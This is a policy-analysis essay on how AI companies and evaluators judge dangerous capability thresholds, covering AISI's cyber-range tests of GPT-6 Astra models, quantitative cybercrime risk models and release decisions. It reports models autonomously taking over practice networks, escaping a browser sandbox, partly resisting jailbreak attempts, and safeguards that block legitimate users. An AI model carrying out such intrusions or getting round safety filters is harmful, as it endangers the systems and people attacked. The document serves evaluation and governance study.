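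Zero Energy differs from real networks in other ways. The software lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off one of Windows's protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which could make an attack easier or harder, since a larger network has more weak points but is more complicated to explore.

The models may be capable of more than this test showed. They had no internet access, and AISI says that better tools, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results.

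Irregular had earlier concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the model's 11 successes in Zero Energy, because Irregular used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. But a company whose threshold mentions hardened targets, as OpenAI's does, could reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on which evaluation it relied on.

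### From none to all

The Astra models could evidently do something that Sol couldn't under these conditions. The setup error doesn't explain why they succeeded and Sol failed, assuming Sol had the same extra access. Luck doesn't explain it either, because twelve successes in twelve runs would be very unlikely if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 74%.

It is much harder to tell how large the improvement was. All the runs used the same network, so they show how reliably a model can break into that network, not how many different networks it could break into. If success depends mainly on finding a route that nobody planted, a slight improvement may take a model from never finding it to finding it nearly every time. Agents' repeated attempts at other tasks have also tended to all succeed or all fail.

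The same improvement can produce a small or large rise in the success rate, depending on which networks the evaluator builds. For example, an evaluator might test two models on ten networks of increasing difficulty, where each model can break into every network up to a certain level and none beyond it. If the first model can break into networks up to the sixth and its successor up to the seventh, the success rate across all ten rises from 60% to 70%. If the evaluator had built only the seventh network, the success rate would have risen from 0% to 100%.

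AISI can't put a number on how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so evaluators can't use the two ranges to measure the gain. Zero Energy is more realistic partly because AISI removed the planted route, but this also makes it harder to tell how close Sol came. When a range has a planted route, evaluators can count the steps a model completes and see progress before any model finishes. Without one, they could still look for milestones that any successful attack would have to pass.

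Sol's failure in every run is weaker evidence than GPT-6.2 Astra's success in all 12 of its runs. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Astra's results also depended on a high token limit. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, so under the 50 million limit that AISI has used for its harder puzzles, at most six of the 12 runs would have succeeded.

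With that budget, however, Zero Energy was saturated the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Completion rates can't distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6 Astra, or either from a much more capable successor, but time and cost still can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, and its median time was 64% lower. These savings would matter to an attacker with many targets, but they don't show whether the newer model could break into a better-protected network.

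Evaluators would learn more from a series of simulated networks that differed in only one respect than from a single very hard one. In the next version of its test, AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others from a foothold inside, which would measure the ability to break in separately from the ability to spread. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders. If evaluators added them to a network that a model already breaks into every time, any fall in the model's success rate would show how much the defenders helped.

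## Turning test results into estimates of harm

GPT-6.2 Astra can take over one hardened practice network for about $168. That result doesn't show how many real networks criminals would attack with such a model, or how much damage they would do. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on both because it refers to additional expected harm. Several research groups have tried to estimate these quantities, mostly for cybercrime, where researchers can count past attacks.

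### The equation

The usual starting point is the expected harm from one type of attack over a year:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Researchers estimate the harm from each type of attack, such as phishing or ransomware, first without the AI model and then with it. They add up the differences across all the types to get the harm the model adds.

In the invented example below, a model doubles attackers' chance of success and also makes attacks so cheap that people attempt ten times as many.

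| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1,000 | 1% | $1 million | $10 million |
| Success doubles | 1,000 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million |
| Attempts also rise tenfold | 10,000 | 2% | $1 million | $200 million |
| The same, but the new attackers are beginners | 10,000 | 0.65% on average | $1 million | $65 million |

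The two changes multiply, so harm rises twentyfold and the model adds $190 million a year. An evaluator who measured only the chance of success would have expected it to add $10 million. Harm also depends on who makes the extra attempts. If they come from beginners who succeed 0.5% of the time, total harm is about a third as high, as the last row shows.

A cyber range or an uplift trial gives fairly direct evidence about the chance of success. The number of attempts depends partly on how many people want to attack and whether they expect the police to catch them. A test can show that an attack has become cheaper or needs less skill, but someone has to judge how many more people will try it. Damage depends on the victims and their defences as well as on the model, which might help a gang find the most valuable files or attack larger companies.

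### Asking experts what a score means

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use expert judgment to connect test scores to all of these terms. The team, based mainly at the research organisation SaferAI, splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker, because AI might attract new attackers as well as speed up existing ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, lists their paper among the few publications the field builds on.

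The researchers first estimate what each term would be without AI, using incident records and past cases. They then choose a benchmark for each term and rank its tasks by difficulty. For about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they ask experts what the term's value would be if that task were the hardest one a model could solve more than nine times out of ten. They join the answers into a curve, which anyone can use to convert a new model's score into an estimate of the term without running another survey.

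Murray and colleagues prefer benchmarks to uplift trials for this purpose because benchmarks are cheap and can compare many models, while a trial covers only one model and soon goes out of date. But the resulting curve is based on what experts believe a score means, and nobody has observed the actual relationship. The method also assumes that a model able to solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at nearly equal rates on Irregular's easy, medium and hard challenges, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

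The team ran one check on its estimates for attacks without AI. It sent an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring about those estimates, though it involved only one reviewer. The check doesn't show that experts can predict how a future model will change the estimates.

### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine types of attack, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The others are data theft with bought passwords, the work of initial access brokers, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

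The scores came from CyBench, the capture-the-flag test, and BountyBench, in which a model has to find, exploit or fix real flaws that companies had paid rewards for.

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because even one required 50 estimates from each person (ten terms at five levels of AI ability). For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

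The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more about quantities as the tasks became harder. One reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious upper limit. Some individual answers were also odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

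For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. On the one scenario both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% lower, the estimate of harm would be about 37 times lower. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

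To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert, draws a plausible value for each term from that expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert affects the average. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each of four terms and another thinks it changes nothing. Keeping their answers separate multiplies the estimate by 16 or by 1, which averages 8.5, whereas mixing their answers within a draw would give an average of about 5.

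The report compares the best models of October 2025, which solved 55% of CyBench and 12.5% of BountyBench, with a hypothetical model that reliably solves every task on both. The October 2025 models increased estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. Estimated harm was significantly higher again for the hypothetical model, partly because the simulated experts expected it to get past specific bottlenecks. For large infrastructure sites, they thought the October 2025 models gave no meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that the hypothetical model probably would.

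In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated harm fell when attackers used the October 2025 models. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than those in the original estimates, leaving out some of the rare, very high values. Leaving out those values lowers the average by itself, so at least part of the fall came from how the simulated experts answered.

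A model like the hypothetical one soon existed. By July 2026, the best score on CyBench had reached about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues. The curves for that benchmark have almost reached their upper end, so they can't distinguish the best models of mid-2026 from much stronger ones.

The report also differs from the invented example above on attempts. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main reason for the increase in harm in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts thought the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. They made these estimates before AI agents could complete an attack on a whole practice network, so these limits may now be weaker.

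### Updating an estimate as evidence arrives

An estimate built this way goes out of date whenever models, attackers or defences change. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using Bayesian networks to keep these estimates current. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. Each possible value of a quantity has a probability, and an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends on the first. When new evidence changes one probability, the software recalculates all the others. SaferAI's nine models are already simple Bayesian networks, but the Berkeley researchers want to combine many more kinds of evidence, including incident reports, red-teaming and studies of how people respond to attacks.

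Their main example, phishing, shows how the updating works. They cite an experiment in which an automated AI system got 54% of its targets to click on a link, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a given campaign uses such a system (this figure is invented). The chance that a target clicks is then 33%. If new incident reports raise the chance that the campaign uses AI to 90%, the chance of a click rises to about 50%. The network can also be used to infer the cause from the outcome. If the chance that the campaign used AI starts at 50%, learning that a target clicked raises it to 82%.

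The proposal treats an expert's opinion as a small set of data. For example, an expert might think 30% of attempts will succeed but be only moderately confident. The researchers could then count this opinion as ten imaginary attempts with three successes. If 20 of 40 real attempts then succeed, the combined estimate is 23 out of 50, or 46%. If the researchers had counted the opinion as 100 imaginary attempts with 30 successes, the same evidence would have moved the estimate only to 36%.

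This lets data gradually outweigh opinion, but it depends on experts knowing how confident to be. In SaferAI's survey, some experts gave wide ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, but other experts' ranges had almost no relation to that distance. An answer far from the average isn't necessarily wrong, but the finding suggests that self-reported confidence is a poor basis for the weights.

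The Berkeley researchers didn't estimate the risk from any model. They acknowledge that there is no standard way to convert an evaluation result into a probability, the step that matters most for a safety decision. They also warn that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats to create demand. Of the checks they suggest, a particularly informative one would be to give the network only what people knew before a major incident and see whether it would have predicted the incident.

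### A common trigger for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues use the same equation to look for a threshold that every company could share. They adopt the SaferAI method's three criteria for a usable indicator, which are that the test isn't saturated, outside researchers accept it as valid, and its tasks resemble the attack in question. CyBench was saturated. A version of another test that OpenAI had run with its own software failed the validity criterion because outsiders couldn't compare its results across companies. The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, did best, although no other group had repeated AISI's results.

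The Last Ones range may not meet the first criterion for much longer. In July 2026, the best models completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps, but models that break into the harder Zero Energy network every time would probably finish it almost every time too.

The proposed trigger, a completion rate distinguishable from zero with a budget of 100 million tokens, is the lowest of several levels. Higher levels would cover finding software flaws without human help and breaking into hardened targets from start to finish.

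Anterola and colleagues' rule lets one lucky run set off the trigger, which it was meant to prevent. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, and with the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough. One completion in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%. A company that wanted evidence of a reliable ability would have to set a higher minimum. A minimum of 5%, for example, would require three completions in ten runs. GPT-5.5 would have missed that minimum on its first published count of two completions and met it on the later count of three.

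The paper also estimates the harm that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would cause if anyone could use it. It starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and divides this among ten types of attack. It assumes that AI adds 2% to 20% more attempts of each type. For the two types that most resemble the test range, ransomware and data theft against large organisations, it uses Mythos Preview's 60% completion rate as the success rate of the extra attempts.

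| Completions of the range | Estimated added harm a year |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | $49.9 billion |
| 2 of 10 | $55.9 billion |
| 6 of 10 | $67.9 billion |

Almost three-quarters of the total comes from phishing, business fraud and other common crimes that don't require a model to finish the range. On these figures, a model that never sets off the trigger already adds nearly $50 billion of harm, and its successor's first completions add comparatively little. Anterola and colleagues say that the trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. That seems right, but it also means that the harm estimate doesn't support setting the trigger at the first completion.

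### Who can use the model

The same model can do more or less harm depending on how a company releases it. Anterola and colleagues start with the harm expected from unrestricted access through a company's own servers, then multiply it by a factor for each other type of release. They double the harm for a model that anyone can download, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The middle column of figures uses the central estimate of cybercrime losses, and the outer two use the low and high ends of its range.

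| Who can use the model | Added harm if losses are $100 billion | If $500 billion | If $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Only vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
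| Only the company's staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these totals with $1 billion, a figure taken from state law. The law applies that figure to a single incident, while the totals cover a year of mostly small crimes. To get below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. Vetting customers appears to do this easily, but only because the authors assume it removes 99.9% of the harm from the least skilled attackers. If it removed 97%, the total would pass $1 billion. The authors describe these factors as targets for auditors to check, and suggest measuring how often vetting lets the wrong people through and how often users get past the filters.

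### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues applied the method to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too limited to produce a threshold. Researchers can compare each term with records of attacks for cybercrime, but for modern, sophisticated biological attacks they have no series of attempts to count, no observed success rate for a full attack, and only hypothetical casualty numbers.

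The tests are also weaker, because none is at once unsaturated, accepted by outside researchers and able to cover a whole attack. They mostly measure the early stages, in which attackers need information, and none in the paper's list measures weapon delivery. Physical obstacles may still stop attackers in later stages, but the paper warns that laboratory automation may be weakening those obstacles. An estimate is also too low if it considers only one of several ways through a stage.

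The paper therefore describes a future trigger that would require experts to estimate how much a model helped at each of the stages that hold attackers back. A simulation would combine their estimates, and the trigger might apply if the chance of success more than doubled in at least a tenth of the simulated outcomes. A European research consortium that includes SaferAI is working on ways to collect such estimates. The forecasts that followed Active Site's trial don't include estimates for each stage, because they went straight from novices' success in the laboratory to the risk of an outbreak.

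Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. But the limit is very loose. Thirty years without a particular kind of attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 10% a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000 a year would take about 300,000 years without an attack.

### How the estimates go wrong

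Anterola and colleagues' figure of $67.9 billion is so precise that someone who sees only the number could easily mistake it for a measurement. The researchers say that most of the inputs are their own illustrative values, including how losses divide among the ten types of attack, how many attempts AI adds and how much each form of release changes the harm. They chose the figures for the ten types to add up to $500 billion.

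The paper contains a good warning against this. When it estimates the chance of success for each phase of a large ransomware attack and multiplies the estimates, the overall chance is 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% it took from the range. Anterola and colleagues call the gap an open question. Using 8.4% instead of 60% would reduce the estimated added harm from the two types of attack on large organisations from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

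Another problem arises when experts use one benchmark score to estimate several terms. If they read too much into the score and overestimate each of four terms by 50%, the estimate of harm will be five times too high. Errors from unrelated sources would partly cancel out, but these all raise the estimate. SaferAI's models depend on two benchmarks, neither of which tests social engineering (tricking people). Yet the October 2025 models increased harm the most in a phishing scenario. The simulated experts had to use a model's performance on technical security problems to infer how well it could deceive people. Murray and colleagues recognise this weakness and would like to use several benchmarks for each term, but the number of questions for experts would then grow very quickly.

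Rare catastrophes make average harm hard to estimate, even in cybercrime. Suppose 999 attacks in every 1,000 do $1 million of damage and the other does $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the single catastrophe. A record of 500 such attacks would have about a 60% chance of containing no catastrophe, and an estimate based on a record without one would be too low by a factor of 11. Murray and colleagues think that experts find such extremes hard to judge intuitively, and they suggest estimating them separately.

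Finally, the assumed baseline can determine the result before anyone tests a model. Against losses of $500 billion a year, a threshold of $1 billion is an increase of 0.2%. If Anterola and colleagues had assumed that AI added only 1% more attempts, their estimate would still have been about $5 billion. This makes their finding about public release robust, but it also means that almost any technology slightly useful to criminals would cross the same threshold.

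The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives existing criminals, because it counts only the additional attempts. For ransomware against large organisations, the paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year with a 50% success rate, and that AI adds 5,000 attempts with a 60% success rate. The extra attempts add $12 billion of harm. If AI also raised the original attackers' success rate to 60%, that would add another $20 billion. But the paper also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. If better defences prevented half of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion.

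### Should an estimate decide a release?

Anterola and colleagues follow *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), which recommends expected harm as the natural measure for misuse. On this view, companies should use risk estimates to help choose their capability thresholds, but the estimates aren't yet good enough to decide whether to release a particular model. A company would decide how much harm it could accept, estimate which capabilities would cause that much harm, and set those capabilities as thresholds in its safety framework. It would then test models for those capabilities and consider the results alongside its safeguards.

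Setting the threshold before a model is ready for release lets people argue about the assumptions while the company has less reason to prefer a particular answer. A bad estimate can still put the threshold in the wrong place. SaferAI's researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions because the simulated experts are so experimental. They publish the figures so that other experts can see exactly where they disagree.

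A numerical prediction can also be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage, followed by yearly losses that show no effect. Such a failure would give cybercrime researchers a reason to review their assumptions within a year or two. But decades without a catastrophic biological attack would be consistent with almost any estimate researchers are likely to make.

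## Deciding that a model has crossed the line

People judge whether the evidence as a whole fits the wording of the threshold. Companies don't appear to have a formula that turns test scores, trial results and estimates of harm into a verdict. For Astra's cyber rating, OpenAI combined automated tests, long attempts by the model to break into real software, and outside testing by Irregular. In biology, it used written tests, experts' attempts to get harmful help from the model, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies.

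Company leaders make the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all its models every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve a report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on a model adding little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that every substantial increase in ability should need approval from both the board and the Trust.

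### Waiting for proof, or acting on doubt

A company can add safeguards either once it has shown that a model has a dangerous ability or once it can no longer rule the ability out. These two rules often lead to different decisions. In the earlier example of a rule-out test, evaluators put the chance that a model was dangerous at 20%, then raised it to 38% after the model passed. The model is still probably harmless, so a company that waits for proof would do nothing, while one that acts on doubt would add the safeguards.

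The better rule depends on how large a loss each error causes. Let p be the chance that the model has the ability, L the net harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the loss they would cause if it doesn't. Adding safeguards lowers the expected loss when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p being greater than C ÷ (C + L).

| Cost of a missed crossing, compared with a false alarm | Add safeguards if the chance of danger is above |
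|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times as high | 20% |
| 19 times as high | 5% |
| 99 times as high | 1% |

A company that waits to act until it is 90% sure a model has crossed the line is treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a missed crossing, which would be hard to defend for biological weapons. But how bad a false alarm is depends on the safeguard. Needlessly filtering a few topics does much less harm than needlessly keeping a model off the market, so the same level of certainty can justify the filter without justifying a delay.

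"Cannot rule out" is also imprecise. No test can show that the chance of danger is zero, so someone has to decide how much doubt justifies the phrase, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have set a number.

### Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's High models

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without being sure the model had crossed the threshold, after results from a weapon-planning trial came uncomfortably close to the company's limit, according to gentic.news. Anthropic's 2024 plans had four layers of protection against misuse: checks on who gets special access, classifiers that screen requests and answers as they happen, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response when someone finds a way round the other layers. A separate standard covered theft of the model.

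OpenAI took the same approach to biology. In June 2025 it said its models were approaching the High level and described the safeguards it was preparing. It began treating models as High that year, but more than a year later it still hadn't established that they belonged at that level. Astra scored above most of OpenAI's thresholds for High, and OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High. It added that laboratory trials might eventually change this conclusion.

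Treating models as High when in doubt therefore becomes less informative over time. Once models pass every test that could have cleared them, each new model is High by default, and the level no longer separates a model that might help a novice a little from one that would help a great deal. The same thing happened faster in cybersecurity. OpenAI first treated a model as High in that area in February 2026, and by September it had retired both of the tests it used for that level because models scored too well on them.

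In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible way to handle the doubt, though an easy one, since the safeguard only required Anthropic to publish a report.

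### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI said it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and was now monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. It took these steps before release because a model that good at breaking into systems could do damage from inside the company.

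OpenAI said on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later. If it had waited for proof, Astra would have spent another 25 days under weaker internal controls. The Hugging Face break-in had already shown that this risk was real.

A model is Critical if it meets either of the framework's two conditions. The first is that it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws, at all levels of severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

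The best evidence on the exploit condition comes from two long tests of widely used software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a browser and of an operating system's kernel (its core), along with standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. Experts monitored the work for safety but could not offer ideas or steer it. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain malicious code. The experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control in less than 12 hours.

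| Wording of the condition | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for unknown flaws | Complete attacks on a browser and an operating system; further flaws found in Irregular's tests | Very little |
| "Hardened" | The official browser release and a hardened configuration of the operating system | Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets |
| "Many" | Flaws in several kinds of product | OpenAI describes complete attacks on only two hardened ones |
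| "Critical systems" | Critical services depend on browsers, operating systems and databases | OpenAI reports no test on, for example, a hospital's or power company's own systems |
| Without human intervention | Experts contributed no ideas | Staff chose the targets, supplied the code and noticed the missing protections |

Having the source code probably mattered less than it seems. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out how a program functions without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four tries, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

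Of the threshold's terms, "many" fits the evidence least well. OpenAI's plain-language explanation of the rating was looser than the framework. It said that Astra could exploit flaws across many "well-protected" systems "without a person guiding each step", and only with the right tools and access. The published evidence supports this description better than it supports the framework's wording. The rating still seems right to me as a precaution, because a model that can break a leading browser and a hardened operating system in under two days each can probably break other products too. But OpenAI judged that the evidence came close enough to the threshold, without showing that Astra met every part of it.

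Irregular's results support part of the rating. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, at least twice Sol's rate in each category. It found a flaw in a widely used database that let an attacker run commands on the server. It also found a way for an app on an up-to-date phone to change or delete text messages when the app only had permission to read them. In Irregular's multi-step scenarios, which bear on the whole-attack condition, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

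Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets is harder to reconcile with a Critical rating. In Irregular's test, Astra's browser attack worked only because the browser's sandbox was switched off, whereas in OpenAI's own test Astra got through the sandbox. The results may differ because of how hard each tester pushed the model, since Irregular gave it no access to the public internet. Astra also failed all seven of the hardest challenges, but this is weak evidence of a limit on its abilities, because a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each challenge would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

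The UK AI Security Institute supported the Critical rating in December, saying that the Astra models' success in its Zero Energy network was consistent with it. This is better evidence on the whole-attack condition than anything OpenAI published in September, because the test described in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) required the models to find their own way through a whole network. There is still some doubt about whether the network counts as "hardened", because it had no defenders and the models were given a head start inside it. Constantin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

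The institute had turned the cyber safeguards off, so its results support OpenAI's rating of the model but don't show whether OpenAI was right to release it, since that decision depended on the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. OpenAI therefore added classifiers, closer monitoring of high-risk accounts and limits on who could use the most advanced cyber features.

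### Anthropic and novel weapons

Anthropic's verdicts in 2026 depended on which weapons threshold it applied. It was largely no longer in doubt about the non-novel threshold, which covers help with known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, says the model had probably crossed that threshold and could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic still rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible" because of its safeguards and other obstacles.

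In June, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons, though it introduced protections for both. Two of three generalist pairs working with the model had outperformed every specialist pair. That result came uncomfortably close to the threshold for novel weapons, which is about replacing scarce experts, but the trial was too small to settle the question and had no control group.

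The August Risk Report, which covered the period to 15 July, reached a similar conclusion. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low but stressed substantial uncertainty, according to Webull. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the report's four risk ratings had risen, but neither was above "low".

Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the specialists either. MCNAIR's outside review notes that this judgment relied heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for this threshold in May, with Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the uncertainty about novel weapons therefore comes from a shortage of good tests.

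gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement create a bias towards "not crossed". If a company needs positive evidence to declare a crossing, a missing or inconclusive test counts in the model's favour. The article suggests intermediate warning levels, which would make a company act while the evidence was still unclear. Anthropic gets some of the same benefit by adding protections before it declares a crossing.

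The formal decision may also matter less than it seems. As Mowshowitz reads the February policy, Anthropic's main extra commitment for a model that crossed the novel-weapons threshold was to write policy recommendations on detecting such threats early.

### What each error costs

False alarms mostly affect people doing legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop tasks by mistake, including long-running ones and some unrelated to security. In cybersecurity, a false alarm can also leave people less safe. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* points out that the restrictions keep some agencies and businesses from using the model to repair their own weaknesses.

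Even accurate safeguards can block far more legitimate users than attackers. Suppose a million people ask a model for help with security work and 100 of them are attackers. Safeguards that block 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else would block 90 attackers and about 10,000 legitimate users.

In biology, the same research can lead to a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure developed from toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked all work on toxins could hinder research like this. But Anthropic also warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

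False alarms can also damage credibility. If a company announces a dangerous new ability and no disaster follows, people may take its next warning less seriously, even if safeguards prevented one.

Failing to notice that a model has crossed the line could be far worse than a false alarm, because a company that discovers its mistake can restrict the model but can't undo an outbreak. The case for restricting a model on uncertain evidence is strongest in biology, both for this reason and because relatively few users need the riskiest help. In cybersecurity, defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, so it makes more sense to give vetted defenders more access than to block everyone.

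The safeguards must also be running for a correct decision to protect anyone. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons were one of the main protections behind its cautious decision about Opus 4, but they did not cover its contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* presents this gap as the most serious disclosure in the August report. Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse.

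### Companies as their own judges

Critics say that companies judge their own models and rewrite the thresholds as the models approach them. The timing of two changes at Anthropic gives this criticism some support. On 14 May 2025, shortly before releasing Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. On 26 May 2026, weeks before judging Mythos 5, it reworded the novel-weapons threshold.

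Companies reply that they learn what is wrong with a rule by trying to apply it. Anthropic said the 2026 wording better matched the threat it was worried about. The change made the threshold easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. Earlier, in 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and said the extra time had made them better. It then revised the rule, extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. This reason is plausible, because hurried tests tend to underestimate what a model can do.

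Revisions would cluster around important decisions under either explanation, so we can't tell from their timing which is right. The content of a change is more informative. The insider exemption is the hardest to defend, because it reduced what Anthropic had to do just as the requirement was about to apply.

Mowshowitz objects more broadly to Anthropic's promise to make a "strong argument" for safety: "They decide what is a good argument." A company that badly wants to release a model can probably find an argument that convinces it. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, so the company is assessing the value of its own business alongside the risks.

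OpenAI's decision on Astra is some evidence against the charge, since the company gave its own model the most serious rating and delayed parts of its development. But the rating was also publicity for Astra's capabilities, and OpenAI released the model two days after announcing it.

Outside review only partly solves this problem. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report, then updated its review to anticipate the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. It published its original review too, so readers can see what it thought of the report as first written. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. But METR's review covered only one section, and it appeared in May, more than two months after the policy that introduced these reports took effect. Mowshowitz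 worries that outside reviews will generally come too late to affect a release, because new models arrive about every two months.

A government could decide instead. Mowshowitz accepts that this has its own dangers, since officials could use a veto over releases as leverage for unrelated demands. He thinks nobody has yet found a process people can trust for judging these arguments.

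## Checking whether real-world harm rose

When a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it is predicting that harm would rise sharply without stronger safeguards. To check the prediction, researchers need to know how much harm there was before and have a measure that would change if harm rose. They also need to work out how much of any change AI caused. All of this is hard for cybercrime, and for biological weapons there is almost nothing to measure.

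### What cybercrime costs

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) compares 27 estimates of cybercrime losses, from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. Its own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion of this. Businesses and public bodies lose another $200 billion, including the cost of responding to attacks, and spend a further $100 billion on defence.

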